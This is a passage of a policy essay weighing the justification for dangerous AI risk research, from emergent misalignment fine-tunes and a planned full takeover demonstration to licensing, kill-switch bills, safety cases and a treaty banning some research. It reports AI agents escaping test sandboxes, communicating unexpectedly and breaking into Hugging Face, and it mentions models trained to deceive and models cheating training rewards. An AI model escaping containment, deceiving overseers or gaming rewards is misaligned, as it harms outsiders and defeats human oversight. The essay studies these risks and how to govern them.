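Building a harmful model is easier to justify if the danger would arise anyway. Virologists disagreed about whether H5N1 could become airborne among mammals, but emergent misalignment has already appeared unexpectedly. A company could cause it by fine-tuning a product on bad data, so studying it adds little to the danger. The harmful versions of gpt-oss are a less clear case. Others could make them only because OpenAI released the weights, but attempts were likely once it had decided to release them. The argument is weakest for traits that ordinary training would probably never produce, such as a wish to make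 people suffer. A model with that trait is more like a mirror bacterium, and even some defenders of model organisms think nobody should build such a model.

A small model that only writes text is much easier to contain than a virus. It cannot infect the person who handles it, and its owner can run it on a computer with no network connection and delete it afterwards. A strong model that can run programs is harder to contain. OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes in July 2026 without any training to do harm, and researchers should expect at least as much trouble from a model trained to deceive them. A leaked model would also be as hard to recall as a virus, because people can make unlimited copies.

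Harmful results are easier to copy in AI research than in laboratory work, which the trial by Hong and colleagues showed to be hard for beginners even with good equipment. Someone with a published data set and an open model can repeat a fine-tuning experiment cheaply. Publishing the examples online may also put them into the training data of later models. How much this matters depends on who would want the result. Betley and colleagues found that their misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a criminal would gain little from them. A model tuned for skill in biology or hacking would be far more useful to a criminal, so OpenAI was right to withhold the ones it made.

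Whether a weaker model can substitute for a more capable one depends on the research question. Betley and colleagues found hardly any emergent misalignment in weaker models trained on insecure code, so a researcher who had tried only those could have missed the effect. But Haseeb and Tahir found high rates of it in a tiny model trained on bad advice. Small models are therefore good enough for many questions about how the effect works, though finding no misalignment in one is poor evidence that a large model is safe. OpenAI had to test gpt-oss itself because it needed to know how dangerous that particular model could become.

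### Which experiments were necessary?

A study passes Selgelid's version of the necessity test if no safer study would have given a similarly useful answer. Studies of emergent misalignment in small models pass easily, since it is hard to think of a safer way to study the effect. The original experiments on GPT-4o also pass, because weaker models showed so little of the effect and the main hazard was unpleasant text. Now that small models also show the effect, anyone who wants to repeat the work on a stronger model should have to name a question that cannot be answered with small ones.

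The laboratory trial was also justified. Written tests had not shown what practical work novices could do, and Hong and colleagues removed nearly all the danger from the tasks. A larger trial with current models would be justified on the same terms, but not if it used a dangerous virus to be more realistic.

OpenAI's test is justified because the company was about to publish the weights. The same test would be harder to justify for a model that nobody outside the company could download or retrain, although a company that feared theft would have some reason to run it. The test would be pointless for a model that had crossed the danger threshold before any harmful tuning. The developer would already have a reason not to release the weights, so the test would create a more dangerous model without changing the decision.

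The most doubtful experiment is a later step that Hubinger and colleagues planned. After demonstrating the parts of an AI takeover separately, such as a harmful goal, deception, and a model's awareness of its own situation, they wanted to "string them together" in a full demonstration. The separate parts can be fairly safe, since a model may have a harmful goal without the skill to pursue it, or the skill without the goal. A strong model with all of them would be what the research is meant to prevent, much as the first open trial of a gene drive may already be the full release.

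A full demonstration might persuade governments that ignored all other evidence, and a weak model may be unable to provide one. But researchers can learn a good deal from a strong model without giving it the means to act. They can test whether a model with no tools or network connection lies to the people questioning it, and whether safety training stops the lying. Until researchers have exhausted such experiments, a full demonstration with a leading model fails the necessity test.

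## Proposals to license, ban or exempt dangerous AI research

No American law would require a company to get permission before building the full demonstration of an AI takeover that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Since the incidents of summer 2026, legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed many ways to restrict or supervise dangerous work. The table lists the main options from least to most restrictive.

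| Option | Who decides | What triggers it | What happens to risk research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for outside researchers | The researcher, within published rules | Good-faith testing of someone else's model | More people can do it |
| Notification | The developer, who must tell a regulator | A planned test or an incident | It continues |
| Accredited testers or testing sites | An accrediting body | A test above a set level of danger | It continues, but in fewer places or with approved people |
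| Licence for each experiment | A regulator | A proposal for a dangerous experiment | It waits for approval |
| Moratorium | A government or the developers | An emergency or a missing safeguard | It stops until someone meets the conditions, apart from exempt work |
| Ban | Legislators or the parties to a treaty | Work towards a forbidden capability | Only exempt work is legal |

### Outside researchers and notification

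Independent researchers can find faults that a developer missed, but many companies' terms of use forbid the probing this requires, and a company can close a researcher's account or sue. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asked companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows rules on disclosing faults, and not to suspend accounts for it. Universities or other independent reviewers could decide who qualifies, so that companies could not favour friendly researchers.

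Companies would make these promises voluntarily, and American law offers little to replace them. In 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against exempting such research from the law on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the main obstacles to the research came from outside that law.

Protecting outside researchers produces more evidence and restricts nobody, so it easily passes the tests of necessity and balance. But the protection should not cover experiments that can affect other people. Getting a chatbot to describe a crime poses little risk, whereas releasing an agent onto the open internet could repeat what happened at AISI.

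Notification burdens developers a little more. A company would tell a regulator before a dangerous test or after something went wrong, though most American proposals cover only reports made afterward. A report would have been useful in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents first found an unexpected way to communicate, if the regulator had staff who could understand it and the power to act on it.

### Who checks the developer?

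Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators already inside a company could question a test before it runs, whereas METR and Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI after the attack. How much this helps depends on the evaluators' powers. If they can watch a test but not stop it, and the company can ask them to leave, their presence amounts to a form of notification.

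*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several competing private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers do with its models. The protection would not cover harm caused by a developer's own tests, because an agent under evaluation is not a customer. Developers would therefore still have a financial reason to contain their tests.

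Developers may choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but a voluntary scheme can't bind a careless company that doesn't join.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed outside checks much like those in Ball's plan, and another state bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that created the first state framework for independent AI auditing, according to AI Central. The people and methods that auditors will need are in short supply. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues conclude in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

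A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies would also have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report incidents. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December.

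As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but nobody had published revised text by the end of that month. The proposed change matters for risk research because states have acted first. If Congress set weak rules and barred stricter ones, it would remove the chance to learn which rules work.

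All of these schemes approve the people who check a developer, but none approves the place where the tests run. NIH did this for biology with its P1 to P4 laboratories. A regulator could inspect a sandbox in the same way, then let different teams use it for tests up to a stated level of danger. Universities could share one, which would help researchers who can't afford their own. The regulator would have to repeat the inspection for stronger models, because they may be able to escape a sandbox that held earlier ones.

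### From licences to safety cases

The best-known licensing proposal is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and give a regulator the means to enforce the standards, including licences to deploy, and perhaps to develop, the most capable models. They thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023 and justified only for the highest risks. The United States did not adopt the proposal, and its current federal review of new models is explicitly not a licensing scheme.

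OpenAI has since proposed something close to a licence within a company. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it says that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. OpenAI would apply them to training, before deployment, but calls full safety cases an aspiration because new abilities can appear at each level of capability.

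A Chinese-language news report, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process works:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must answer it.
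3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
4. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, the company must be ready to pause every run that relied on it.

This process puts the burden of proof on the people who want to do the work, as strong precaution requires, but they only have to show that the risk is acceptable, not prove that the work is safe. The dissenting report is particularly useful, since one might have refuted Fouchier's estimate of one escape in 33 billion years. Any pause is also provisional, because the team knows which argument it has to fix.

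In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is more independent than a research manager, may oversee these decisions. The weakness is that everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI. Auditors are to have enough access to check the argument in a safety case, but the people bearing the risk have no representative in the decision.

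The company also wants its rivals to accept similar limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further, which would amount to a licence. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the threshold lies or how to pass the check.

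### Powers to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

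According to AI Central, Lieu and Moran argue that the government needs a specific power to suspend AI models, because officials had to use export controls to suspend Anthropic's in June. The bill would also let officials slow a system down without shutting it off, which would make a proportionate response easier.

The bill is poorly suited to the incident that prompted it. Developers would have to report, within 15 days, only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Covered systems must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so a new model might escape coverage for its first year, when people know least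 about it.

Some exclusion for tests is sensible, like the one in California's SB 53. But the sponsors' wording protects the developer and does nothing for an outsider such as Hugging Face. They could exclude only misbehaviour that stays inside the test and require a report when it reaches an outsider.

Senate negotiators have discussed a different approach, a "duty of care". According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters report, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wants to block the release of an unsafe model. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might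 introduce the bill in mid-September, but they were still negotiating on 15 September. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable", and the proposal's effect depends almost entirely on that. A court could read the word as requiring good containment, since a careful developer would not connect an unguarded model to the internet. It could also defer to whatever most companies do, which would have been a low standard in early July 2026. Judicial review is still an advantage. In *Mack v. Califano*, a judge weighed the danger of the polyoma experiment against the harm of delaying it, and the two sides in a dispute over an AI model would at least have to weigh the same considerations in public.

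Under either bill, an order to stop a model could also stop research into why it was dangerous. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators. An order should also state who may run the model during the investigation, and under what conditions.

### A treaty that bans some research

The most detailed proposal for a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a full draft treaty. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods. The treaty is stricter than most earlier proposals, though *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already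 called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

The treaty limits the amount of computing that developers may use to train a model:

- They may not use more than 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about five times that.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, they must hand over their code and data beforehand. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list.
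- Below 10²² operations, they need no approval.

Limits on computing alone would not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a model now needing 10²⁴ operations would need only

10²⁴ / 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹,

which is below the level that requires any approval. The treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, along with research that would make cheating harder to detect. An international body would class each restricted activity as *controlled*, meaning allowed but monitored, or *prohibited*. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

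Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it passes the necessity test here because milder options would fail. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments that wait for a warning may wait too long. Licensing would not help much if regulators don't know how to make an advanced model safe either. Scher and colleagues argue that, on balance, even a 10% chance of extinction justifies giving up some useful AI.

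Readers who accept the 10% figure will find the necessity argument hard to dismiss. But it also assumes that warnings will come too late. In the summer of 2026, agents escaped, companies noticed within days or months, and several companies paused, which is some evidence against that assumption. Scher and colleagues could answer that the next model may not leave anyone able to pause. Data from weaker models can't settle this, which is a reason to prefer rules that people can tighten quickly.

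The treaty would still allow much risk research. A team with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, so most studies of small model organisms could train their models without approval. People could keep testing existing models, and the international body could exempt "safety evaluations" even above the limit.

The ban would be most likely to hinder research into the problems of models that don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems of aligning AI with human interests to appear only at advanced levels of capability. They would lift the ban once researchers had, among other things, a years-long record of solving such problems. If the hardest ones appear only in models that nobody is allowed to build, that record will be incomplete, as the evidence was under the 1974 halt. The treaty allows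 exceptions, which the body's director would grant to activities "deemed safe". But the United States or China could veto any exception, so either could block a rival's safety research for reasons unrelated to safety.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there was no political will for the treaty as of 2025, and they propose starting with measures that build trust. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 that they would introduce a permanent ban on superintelligence. A permanent ban is harder to defend than the treaty, because the treaty describes what would end it.

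### Rules for companies, but not for tests

AI Central points out that the break-in at Hugging Face was a failure of containment during a test, and that the main remedies proposed don't address it. The Senate proposal, OpenAI's call for audits and incident reports, and Amodei's embedded evaluators all concern how a company is organised or whether it may sell a product. None of them specifies how to build a sandbox or run an evaluation. AI Central suspects that preventing the next failure is not the proposals' main aim.

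The criticism of the bills is largely right, and the Kill Switch Act's testing exclusion supports it. The suspicion about motives is weaker. An auditor or embedded evaluator could examine a sandbox if the rules provided for it, and legislators may have left the details to an agency. Two weeks after the criticism appeared, OpenAI also published safety-case guidelines that cover containment. They call for several layers of isolation, constant attempts to break out, and records that nobody can alter, but the company can change its own guidelines.

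The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, is the proposal in Congress closest to a rule on conduct. According to WLRN, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidelines on tracking AI agents, checking who built them and monitoring what they do. Such monitoring might have caught AISI's agents earlier, but the guidelines would be for organisations that use agents, and would help with testing only if NIST wrote them with testing in mind.

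A rule on conduct could apply whenever someone runs a capable model with its safeguards off and gives it tools. The evaluator would have to monitor the test as it ran, name a person with the authority to stop it, and keep the model off the live internet unless a reviewer agreed that the test needed access. The rule would mostly make compulsory what OpenAI and AISI already do. It would satisfy the necessity test better than most of the bills because it would restrict only the dangerous part of the research.

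### Objections to licensing

Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and small ones often can't. AI Central argues that audits, duties of care and embedded evaluators would therefore protect the leading companies from competition. It points out that OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills just as the company called for mandatory federal rules. It also argues that developers who publish their models' weights have no central organisation where an evaluator could work.

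That last point is true of the thousands of people who modify open models, but not of the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, which trained gpt-oss. The broader worry is reasonable, and legislators can reduce it by exempting small developers, as the Kill Switch Act does. But an exemption based on revenue suits rules about products better than rules about experiments. A start-up with no customers can run a test as dangerous as OpenAI's, and the attack on Hugging Face would have been just as harmful whatever the attacker's revenue.

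Licensing could also shut out independent researchers, who provide some of the best checks on companies. A university team might give up on a question if it had to wait six months for a regulator's answer, as some virologists probably have. The usual reply is to license only the dangerous work. MIRI's treaty does this by covering only work above a set amount of computing power, and a shared, accredited sandbox would do it by containing the test. But outsiders who want to study the strongest models already need a company's permission, so a public licence with published criteria might give them more access than they have now.

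Some also fear that research will move abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. This is a serious objection to a national moratorium but a weak one to containment rules, because a developer gains little by moving a test overseas to avoid building a better sandbox, and it will still want to sell the model at home. The objection is stronger for a slow licence than for a strict one, because a company can plan for a demanding standard but not for an indefinite delay.

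The hardest objection is that the systems to be covered are difficult to define. Ball argues that any threshold for "frontier" models soon covers ordinary ones, and that rules based on the computing used in training missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to later training. Companies also update their models so often that it is unclear when one model becomes another. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities than computing, but nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. The planned Sanders–Casar ban, for example, would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A court could decide that this includes models already on sale, or that it includes no model anyone will build for years.

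Ball proposes regulating the company, including its internal models and research practices. This works well for a firm like OpenAI but badly for a university or a government institute, which may run one dangerous test a year. For those, it makes more sense to define which tests need a licence. An inspector can check whether a model has its safeguards switched off and can reach the internet, and these criteria do not go out of date when someone invents a better training method. A licence could still use a rough measure of capability to exclude very weak models. If the measure wrongly includes a harmless model, researchers have to keep it in a good sandbox for some time, which is a much smaller burden than an unnecessary ban.

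### Would developers relabel their work?

Any exemption for safety research gives a company a reason to describe its other work as safety research. In AI it could often do so honestly. According to 卜, OpenAI instructs staff in its guidelines to find and repair faulty training environments so that models can't earn rewards by cheating. These repairs make a model both safer and better at the tasks customers pay for. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences steer the training, came partly from safety researchers and helped turn language models into commercial products.

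A reviewer can catch obvious pretexts by asking whether a study's design fits its stated aim, as the International Court of Justice did with Japan's whaling. If a company says it is studying deception but mainly measures how well the model writes software, it is probably trying to improve the model's coding. This test won't catch work that serves both aims well.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict any research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence, whatever the researchers call it. American and Chinese auditors could be embedded in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. This would make it much harder to avoid the restrictions by relabelling research. But the treaty would also restrict honest safety work that happens to make models more capable, and the researchers would then depend on the *controlled* category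 or a special exception.

That drawback may be acceptable if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe. For less extreme rules, a better approach is to reduce what a company gains by labelling its work safety research. Safety research could be exempt from a ban but still subject to containment rules, so that a false label would not let anyone run a careless test. Reviewers could also require a company to publish what it learned and keep the experimental model out of its products. The London framework on ocean fertilisation similarly bars people from making money directly from an experiment.

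A company could still use the knowledge in its next product, and it should if the knowledge makes the product safer. Someone would have to judge whether the knowledge did only that, and few people can. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Such a small group is easier to monitor, but many of the people best able to recognise disguised capability research are employed to do capability research themselves. Governments that want to exempt safety research will have to hire some of them, or pay to train others, before companies start applying for exemptions.
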